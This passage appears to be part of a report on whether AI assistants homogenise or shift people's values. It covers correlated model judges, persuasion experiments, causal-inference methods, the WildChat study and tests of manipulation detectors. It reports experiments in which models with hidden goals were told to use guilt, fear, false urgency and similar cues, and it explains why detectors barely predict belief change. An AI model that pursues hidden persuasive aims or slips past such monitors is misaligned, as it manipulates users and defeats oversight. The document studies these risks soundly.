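A panel of different models provides fewer independent judgements than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure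 above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same quality. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across three sets of questions.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs each came from two different developers. Other results vary. *SynthAVE* (2026) had 21 combinations of model and prompt judge product data, and found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Even so, the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. A panel of 13 in *RoPoLL* (2026) had average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, which made it worth at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. At Kohli's correlation, a resident who consults three assistants about burglary gets the equivalent of 1.7 independent opinions.

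Those studies used questions with reference answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested open questions by asking 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of first answers in an older survey of American students. In 14 categories with full human data, counting one vote per model, the variety of answers was equivalent to 2.2 equally common answers for the models and 8.9 for people. Models that did not give the most common answer tended to share a second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The gap between models and people is large, although the comparison is inexact because the survey participants listed many examples per category and the models gave one.

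*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the re-examination published in September 2026, is a reason not to exaggerate how much models' answers converge. The original researchers had described the models' metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. The re-examination checked responses supplied by those researchers and found rivers in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, with the rest spread across other images. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics it tested. Some convergence remained after a fairer comparison. Pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the original similarity threshold two to three times as often as pairs known to express different ideas. But the river is an ancient human metaphor for time, so models that favour it may only be reflecting human usage. Parikh's census makes the comparison with people that the re-examination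 lacked, but only for single words, and nobody has yet made it for longer answers about values.

The models may resemble each other because they learned from similar text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a model on examples that included one odd metaphor, "time is a sandwich", and a river was still its most common comparison for time, at 48%. Changing this took five to seven copies of the odd example. They conclude that early training on general text creates the preference, and that later training reveals and strengthens it. If so, assistants that companies train separately can still have the same leanings.

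There is little direct evidence about values. Parikh cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard on which models forced to choose between options ranked them almost identically. Törnberg and colleagues showed that feedback from politically different audiences can make models diverge, but then residents who pick an assistant that suits their views may each hear only one side.

### Groups of people and AI agents

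AI agents can also be members of the group that forms an agreement. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants played 40 rounds of a description game. In every round, the experimenters paired them at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player wrote one sentence describing it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

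The researchers varied the share of agents from 0 to 75% and measured how similar the final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also measured how far each side moved towards the other's opening descriptions.

| Share of agents | People and agents | Final similarity | Which side moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.70 | No agents to compare |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | Agents, though perhaps by chance |
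| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.73 | People |

Groups of three agents and groups of eighteen agreed about equally strongly, but on different things. Typical words included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with eighteen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the use of comparisons with real things fell from 0.80 with three agents to 0.05 with eighteen, and descriptions of action fell from 0.39 to zero.

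People in the 75% group were less satisfied with the final description than people in the 12.5% group, but they had become more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took to be AI. People in groups with fewer agents had resisted such sentences. Chen and colleagues attribute this to conformity. The agents' wording was similar from the start and changed little, so it soon became the group's norm. When the researchers instructed agents in a one-third group to stick to their own wording, final similarity fell by 9.6%, but the agents' influence on the ideas grew relative to their influence on the vocabulary. When the agents used a weaker model, people converged more among themselves.

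Judging by the number of people recruited, each share of agents was tested with only one group. The significance tests compare individuals, but 24 players who have influenced each other for 40 rounds are not 24 independent observations. A group might have done badly because two stubborn people happened to be in it. The rise and fall in agreement needs to be replicated with many groups before anyone relies on the percentages of agents at which agreement changed direction.

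Some of the markers could still be useful in the city. The council could check whether residents' reasons have moved towards the assistant's original answers or the assistant's answers have moved towards theirs, though it would need a baseline of both. It could look for residents replacing details from their own streets with general phrases such as "public order". It could also ask residents whether they are satisfied with the position they share, since people may go along with a view they do not much like.

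A picture game may be a poor guide to how people come to agree on values. The players earned money for matching and lost nothing by calling a rabbit a triangle. They were settling on a convention, like which side of the road to drive on, and did not have to believe it. Holding a value can require sacrifice, and people may defend it because of their religion, their family or a bad encounter with the police. The drop in satisfaction may be the marker that applies least well to values, because a resident who has sincerely absorbed a value from the assistant may be content with it.

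### Teachers and scriptures as common sources

Someone might object that people have always taken their values from shared sources. If agreement among 1,000 residents who learned from one assistant counts as only a few independent judgements, then so should agreement among a congregation that reads one scripture or a class that had one teacher.

The formula also applies to agreement that comes from older shared sources, such as books and teachers. If a thousand believers accept a moral rule because the same book contains it, they have not made a thousand independent judgements that it is true. But there were usually more of these older sources. Suppose 40 teachers each taught 25 of the 1,000 residents, and every pupil copied the teacher completely. Each resident would share a teacher with 24 of the other 999, so the average correlation would be 24/999 and the effective number of independent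 judgements would be exactly 40. If all 1,000 copied one assistant, it would be 1. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems that gather and pass on opinion. They find that several local systems, each specialising in a topic, reliably improve what a community learns, and that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

A scripture also differs from an assistant because its text does not change with its readers' opinions. This makes λ₁ zero in the lock-in model, so the loop cannot start however much people trust the book. Preachers do respond to their congregations, but they have usually faced rival preachers and centuries of argument over what the text means.

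The objection is strongest where everyone had the same source, as in the isolated village with one church and one schoolteacher. Rulers who cited agreement under a state church as the wisdom of a whole people overstated their evidence.

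## Testing whether AI caused the change

Even if all 300 new supporters repeat the assistant's arguments, they might have come to favour safety without it, because they could have drawn the same arguments from a newspaper or a crime wave. To measure the assistant's effect, the council would have to compare the city with how it would have changed over the same two years without the assistant. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so investigators look for a comparable group of people instead. If support in a similar city without an assistant rose from 55% to 75%, the assistant would probably account for about ten points of the first city's thirty-point rise.

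### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

The easiest comparison group is residents who rarely use the assistant. In the earlier example, 70% of frequent users put safety first, compared with 45% of everyone else. That 25-point gap may predate the assistant. People who worry about burglary have more to ask it, and people who dislike surveillance may avoid a council service that could record what they type. This self-selection could account for the whole gap.

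The council could compare AI users with non-users of the same age, income and district. The two groups might still differ in ways the council hasn't measured, such as how much they distrust officials.

Friendships also make influence hard to identify, because people both influence their friends and choose friends who resemble them. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. Members of a group may behave alike because they respond to each other's behaviour, because they respond to the kind of people in the group, or because they share traits and circumstances. An observer who knows only how the group behaves often cannot separate these causes. In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that even a full record of who was friends with whom, and who changed when, may not be enough. If people chose their friends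 for an unrecorded trait that also affects their opinions, the record can look the same whether friends influenced each other or were already alike.

A resident and the assistant also influence each other. If she starts by complaining about a break-in, it will probably reply about break-ins. If both talk more and more about safety over a year of conversations, the assistant may be persuading her or following her lead.

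### What happens when researchers assign the conversation

Random assignment removes self-selection. If researchers randomly assign people to talk to either a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including traits nobody measured. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance can then be attributed to the conversation, provided that similar people drop out of each group.

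*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and others, reports the largest early experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personalising the messages or using a larger model mattered less. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the researchers warn that even people with little computing power could use such training to build persuasive systems.

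*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chatbot that discussed something non-political, and did not tell them whether their partner was human.

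| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by about four points. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

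Dropout can bias a randomised experiment because the groups that remain may no longer be comparable. In the first two of the four studies, people who talked to a human were somewhat more likely to leave before the final rating. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. When participants in the donation study made a new decision about 4.5 months later, the researchers found no remaining effect from either the AI or the human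 persuaders. The researchers had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not their plan for the follow-up.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American experiment, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the overall shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

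The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. People whose chatbot backed Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people whose chatbot backed Trump. The equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. These differences overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because they compare two groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions. When the same people were compared before and after, the pro-Harris chatbot had raised her support by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot had raised his by 1.4. An assistant that leans only towards safety should have an effect closer to these before-and-after changes.

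*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later. It also reports that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at encouraging supporters, and that shifts reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. That measure concerned psychedelic drugs, and fewer people may have had settled opinions about them than about Donald Trump.

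Writing assistants can have similar effects without a debate. In Jakesch's 2023 experiment, a biased assistant shifted people's later survey answers. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a 2026 follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned people about the bias. Wise, Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing values in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which asked 336 people whether to change American defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one of two chatbots that framed the choice around particular values. The framing changed the budgets people chose, which shows that a chatbot can affect how people apply values to a decision, but not that their values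 changed.

### When answers drift towards the middle without persuasion

People chosen for unusually high or low answers tend to answer closer to the average the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. If the average and spread of answers stay the same, the expected second answer is the average plus *r* times the first answer's difference from the average, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of answers. For example, if the average is 5.5 and *r* is 0.8, people who first answered 7.5 will average 5.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.1 the second time. A chatbot that had argued for a lower answer might appear to have persuaded them, even if it had no effect.

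Regression to the mean matters for the moral-judgement study with 53 participants, because its chatbot always pushed people in the same direction as regression would. Participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to the chatbot for five minutes. For four events, it pushed them towards the midpoint of 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

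Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings that the chatbot had pushed down averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings that it had pushed up rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, but only 26 of the 47 had given any rating low enough to count. Ratings for the events followed by harmless chat barely changed. That comparison is limited because those ratings started at about 5.5 on average, so high ones could have drifted down and low ones up without changing the average.

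The researchers therefore split the comparison events into those with high and low first ratings. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed, which is good evidence of a short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the comparison group fell on their own, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers took this as a sign that persuasion had lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so the study's claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks looks doubtful. For low ratings, the follow-up check included about 20 people and found no statistically significant difference.

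A future study could avoid the problem by randomly assigning the direction of persuasion. If half of the people who start at 7 hear the case for strictness and the other half hear the case for leniency, regression to the mean will affect both halves equally.

One result from the Canadian election experiment has the same weakness. The pro-Carney chatbot had no clear overall effect on how likely his supporters said they were to vote. When Lin and colleagues divided supporters by their first answer, those who started below 100% had risen by 5.4 points and those who started at 100% had fallen by 1.2. Someone who starts at 100% can only stay there or go down, so part of this pattern would probably have appeared even after a conversation unrelated to the election.

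### From individuals to whole communities

Experiments that randomise individuals can miss effects that spread between people. Suppose the council gives the assistant to a random half of residents. Its users move six points towards safety, then talk to their neighbours without it, who move three. The difference between the groups is three points, which understates the effect on users and misses the effect on non-users. To include the spread in its estimate, the council would have to randomise whole towns, giving the assistant to some and not to others. The towns should be far enough apart that their residents seldom influence each other.

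Most services reach different places at different times, which can allow a similar comparison. Suppose the northern districts get the assistant in January and the southern districts in July. By July, support for safety has risen eight points in the north and five in the south, so the estimated effect is three points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that support would have risen equally in both places without the assistant. Choosing the order at random makes that assumption much more plausible than starting with the districts that complained most about crime.

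When an AI assistant is released in stages, comparing late districts with early ones can mislead analysts. Suppose the north gets the assistant in January and the south gets it in July. In each region, it shifts people's views by three points in the first six months and another three in the next six. Between July and December, both regions therefore shift by three points, and the assistant appears to have no effect. Analysts should instead compare late districts with places that still have no assistant.

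If everyone already has access, the council can check whether people who use the assistant more also change more (a dose-response relationship). But people choose how much to use it, so comparing heavy and light users runs into self-selection again. The council can instead randomise encouragement, for example by sending a monthly reminder to a randomly chosen half of residents. Suppose 60% of people who get reminders become frequent users, compared with 30% of the rest, and support for safety ends up 1.5 points higher among those who got reminders. Only the extra 30% who became frequent users because of the reminder could have produced the difference, so the effect on them is 1.5/0.3, or five points. This works only if residents don't influence one another and the reminder neither directly changes anyone's view of safety nor makes anyone use the assistant less.

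In one randomised condition, Hackenburg and colleagues also made the AI write messages about as short and slow as the coached debaters' own. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. This shows that cutting the overall flow of information reduced persuasion, but length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

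A change in the assistant's leaning would be especially informative. If the supplier removes a lean towards safety and support for safety then drops in the districts that received the update first, a citywide crime wave is an unlikely explanation. The absence of a drop would be harder to interpret, because people may keep a view after its source has gone. Laboratory experiments have tested part of this idea by assigning people to models with different leanings. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a study of 299 Democrats and Republicans that included obscure topics such as covenant marriage. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that a few messages were enough to sway people. The study shows that opinion can move towards a model's leaning, but because each model's leaning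 was fixed, it does not show whether a population's views follow when that leaning changes.

### How many people such a study needs

Small shifts take very large studies to detect. Suppose the council compares two random groups with true support of *p*₁ and *p*₂. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

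(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% requires 7.84 × 0.4996/0.0004, or about 9,800 people per group. Detecting the city's full rise from 55% to 85% requires only 33 per group. With 1,000 people per group, the council could reliably detect a shift of about six points near 50%, but would miss most smaller ones. The encouragement study above would need about 17,000 people per group, because its reminder moved overall support by only 1.5 points.

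Randomising communities increases the required sample size again because people in the same town resemble each other. The intra-community correlation measures this resemblance. With 200 people from each community and a correlation of only 0.01, the council must multiply its sample by 1 + 199 × 0.01, or 2.99. It then needs about 29,000 people per group, from about 147 communities.

Surveying more people in each town does little to reduce the number of towns the trial needs. Kish's formula again limits how much correlated judgements can add. At a correlation of 0.01, even a huge sample from one town gives no more information than 100 independent people. Detecting the two-point shift would take at least 98 towns per group, even if the council interviewed every resident. A single city cannot run such a trial, but a supplier that serves several hundred towns could.

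Interviewing the same people before and after helps more. If their two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the required sample by about half when individuals are randomised, from 9,800 to roughly 5,000 per group. This method works only if the council measured opinion before the assistant became available.

### The WildChat study

Qiu and colleagues looked for effects of AI in real conversations to test the feedback loop behind their lock-in theorem. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT on a free website, recorded over about a year. They removed almost 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use, then tested whether users' own messages had become less varied.

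They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters further up. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely pairs of concepts are related. Take two concepts *u* and *v* at random from a set of messages, and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree has |*T*| concepts and that cluster has |*T*ᵤᵥ|, lineage diversity is

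*D* = (log |*T*| − log *E*[|*T*|/|*T*ᵤᵥ|]) / log |*T*|,

where *E* means the average over all pairs.

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both concepts, the ratio is 1 and *D* is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 100 concepts, the ratio is 100 and *D* is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, *D* is 0.

Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few very close pairs can dominate the result. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, the average ratio is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101, and *D* is again about 0.5. A fall in lineage diversity could mean that most people's ideas had become slightly more similar, or that a small number of repeated concepts had become more common. Removing automated messages makes the second explanation less likely but may not rule it out.

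To look for a cause, the researchers used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope at a particular date. A simple version fits diversity at time *t* as *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀), where *t*₀ is the day the website switched to a new version of the model. The slope is *b* before the switch and *b* + *c* after it, so a negative *c* means the trend bent downwards. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as users' growing experience, change gradually and would not bend the trend on that day.

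The main measure turned downwards at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Other measures gave broadly similar results for the GPT-4 switch and the first GPT-3.5 switch, but mixed results for the second GPT-3.5 switch. The researchers also studied the most active 1% of users, adjusting for who each user was, the date, the language and how long the person had been using the site. In these users, diversity was lower after more updates on all six versions of the measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07). All six came from the same conversations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between six separate studies would be.

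The longer trends did not all support the hypothesis. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have shifted specialised tasks from one model to the other. They concede that this would not explain why the difference persisted for value-related concepts. When they counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

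The researchers call the findings early-stage evidence. They acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same times and that they do not know why the drops occurred. They also have to assume that WildChat conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general, because OpenAI may not have trained its models on WildChat. A kink is also hard to attribute to a feedback loop, because a new model version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human writing. It may be better at programming, refuse different requests or attract different users, and any of these could change what people type. The measure also records which subjects people mention, not which side they take.

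The council could borrow the method, but it should look at residents' survey answers as well as what they type to the assistant, and run the same test on dates when no update happened. If one week in five shows a change in trend as large as the one at the update, the update is not a convincing cause.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

Most of the experiments tested chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade. In the election studies, participants also knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects may not carry over to real politics. These experimental conditions are also very different from those of a resident asking the assistant when the library opens.

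There is some evidence that AI can shift opinions without anyone intending it to. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events, which nobody had designed to persuade, shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and could occur even when the facts were right. This experiment is closer to the city's case of a slight, unplanned lean than any debate with a chatbot is.

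Other conversations involving AI have changed people's positions little or not at all. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Some conversations made people feel warmer towards the other party or cooler towards their own, but their views on the issue hardly changed, and almost all the effects had disappeared after a month. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in heated political conversations. The conversations improved, but people's policy positions did not change. People may be harder to persuade on an issue they picked because they care about it than on one they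 have just read a summary of.

Laboratory results also give a rough check on the city's 30-point rise. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If all 450 residents per 1,000 who did not put safety first had one such conversation and switched at the same rate, 216 would switch, fewer than the 300 needed to match the rise. Most of the effect would probably fade within months, and a lasting value may be harder to change than an opinion on one policy. If the assistant caused the whole rise, it probably did so through many conversations or with help from neighbours and the news.

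The total effect of repeated conversations depends heavily on how fast the effect of each one fades. Suppose a resident has one ordinary conversation a week, each moves her 0.2 points towards safety on a 100-point scale, and each effect fades at a constant rate. If a third of the effect survives after a month, as in the election experiments, her total shift levels off at about 0.9 points. If 15% survives after ten months, roughly as in the study with expert persuaders, it levels off at about 4.6 points. Both figures assume that every conversation moves her as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions still to be tested.

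Qiu and colleagues propose a way to test the effects of everyday use without an AI company's cooperation. Volunteers could install a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows them, and each would be randomly assigned a version. In the city, half of the volunteers could see the assistant's usual answers and half could see answers edited to remove the lean, while both groups kept asking about whatever they liked. A difference between the groups' values a year later would show the lean's effect in ordinary use.

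## What conversations and system records show about the method of influence

If a trial in the city showed that the assistant's lean had moved residents' views three points towards safety, the council would still not know whether the assistant had given them good reasons or exploited their fears, or whether anyone had intended the change. Transcripts are the best evidence of the method, while most evidence of intention is in the supplier's records.

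### Reading transcripts for signs of manipulation

An analyst reads a transcript for signs that the assistant bypassed a resident's reasoning about, for example, whether to support cameras in her neighbourhood. The assistant may have made a false claim, such as saying that burglary has doubled. It may also have pressured her by saying that all her neighbours have already agreed, or flattered her for being responsible. If she asked for help deciding and it replied that opposing cameras is selfish, it substituted its own moral judgement for hers. A hidden aim is harder to spot because the assistant seldom states it, but one clue is that its replies keep returning to burglary whatever she asks.

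Researchers can't read a million conversations themselves, so they use a language model as a classifier. They define each sign, add a few examples, and ask the model whether a reply contains the sign or how severe it is. Then they compare a sample of the model's answers with people's.

How well a classifier's labels match human labels depends heavily on the sample. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind built a classifier for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The classifier was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched people's labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged.

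People also struggle to label the hard cases. When experts labelled a few of them, their agreement with the classifier was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below 0. If the assistant tells a resident the true burglary figure for her street, one reader may see an appeal to fear and another a relevant fact, and a better classifier won't settle which reader is right.

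### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Even a reliable count of cues would not show whether they changed anyone's mind. The DeepMind researchers tested for such changes with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100. For British and American participants, one of the policies was police use of live facial recognition in public places, an issue close to the city's own dispute.

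The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Others talked to the same model when it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The rest read a set of cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

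In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Topic | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
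| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, using more than three times as many manipulative cues made no detectable difference to how many people changed sides, or to petitions and donations. Instructions to manipulate did help in the health conversations, and in finance they helped to strengthen views that people already leaned towards. The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success, but this rests mainly on the policy conversations because they did not count cues in the health or finance ones.

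They also found that participants changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or sowed doubt about people's surroundings. But the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, so this does not show that fear fails to persuade. To find out whether break-in stories persuade residents, the council would have to remove them from a random half of conversations and compare the results.

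Google DeepMind was testing its own model, so it had an interest in the outcome. The study covered single conversations, and the funds, supplements and charities were all invented. Its measure of changing sides counts a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 0 to 49. Results from one country may not apply in another, as participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Simulated participants are an even poorer substitute for the people being studied. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies to human participants contained manipulative cues, compared with 64.5% when a language model played the participant.

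### Predicting how far a belief will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared existing manipulation detectors with changes in belief. For the study, called PUPPET, researchers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Can companies be trusted with my data?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For that question, the statement was that companies generally act in users' best interests. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

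GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a benign hidden aim or none, depending on the condition. A harmful aim might be to play down privacy concerns so that people shared more data, and the benign version would be to encourage people to protect their data. In some conditions GPT-4o also had the participant's personal profile.

Shen and colleagues took the prompts from four earlier detection tools and calculated nine scores for every conversation. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.14. Shen and colleagues note that the tools may still be good at finding manipulative language, which they were designed to do. But a council that ranked conversations by such a score would learn very little about which residents had changed their minds.

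Four language models did better when given the transcript and the person's first rating and asked to predict the second. Their predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46, which is well above chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The best model's typical error was about 20 points. Since actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, predicting the average shift for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

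The predictions were no more reliable for the group as a whole. Participants moved 3.3 points on average. Without personal information about them, GPT-4o predicted 2.0 points, DeepSeek's model 3.2, Google's 5.5 and Meta's 6.1. According to the paper's abstract, models systematically underestimate how much people shift, but two of these four overestimated it. If the council used transcripts to estimate the assistant's effect on the city, the choice of model could triple its estimate.

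The other two large transcript studies came from companies testing their own products, and this one did not. But it has a related weakness, because GPT-4o both generated the AI side of the conversations and produced the detectors' scores, and a model may fail to detect patterns in its own output. The researchers also avoided high-stakes subjects, relied on participants' own reports of their beliefs, and observed each participant for only one session. Manipulation that builds up over months might leave different traces.

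### Moral verdicts in ordinary conversations

Experiments show what a model does when researchers give it a goal. The largest analysis of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which covered 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude over a week in December 2025. The team came from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

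The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does next. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, "none" means the assistant helps users work out what they themselves care about, while "severe" means users systematically hand their moral judgement over to it.

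Severe potential was rare. It was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

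In the conversations flagged for value judgements, users nearly always asked for the judgement themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?". Claude often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic", and users rarely objected. A similar exchange happens on a smaller scale when a resident asks whether it is selfish to oppose cameras and gets a plain yes.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower when the transcript contained signs that users had acted on the advice against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. So even if users are satisfied with the council's assistant, it may still be affecting their judgement. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations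 during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

Anthropic supplied the product, the data and the classifiers. It published its prompts, so others can apply them elsewhere, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations. The main validation result, that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, is weaker than it sounds. The scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter because severe ratings are so rare. Wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the 0.076% reported. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

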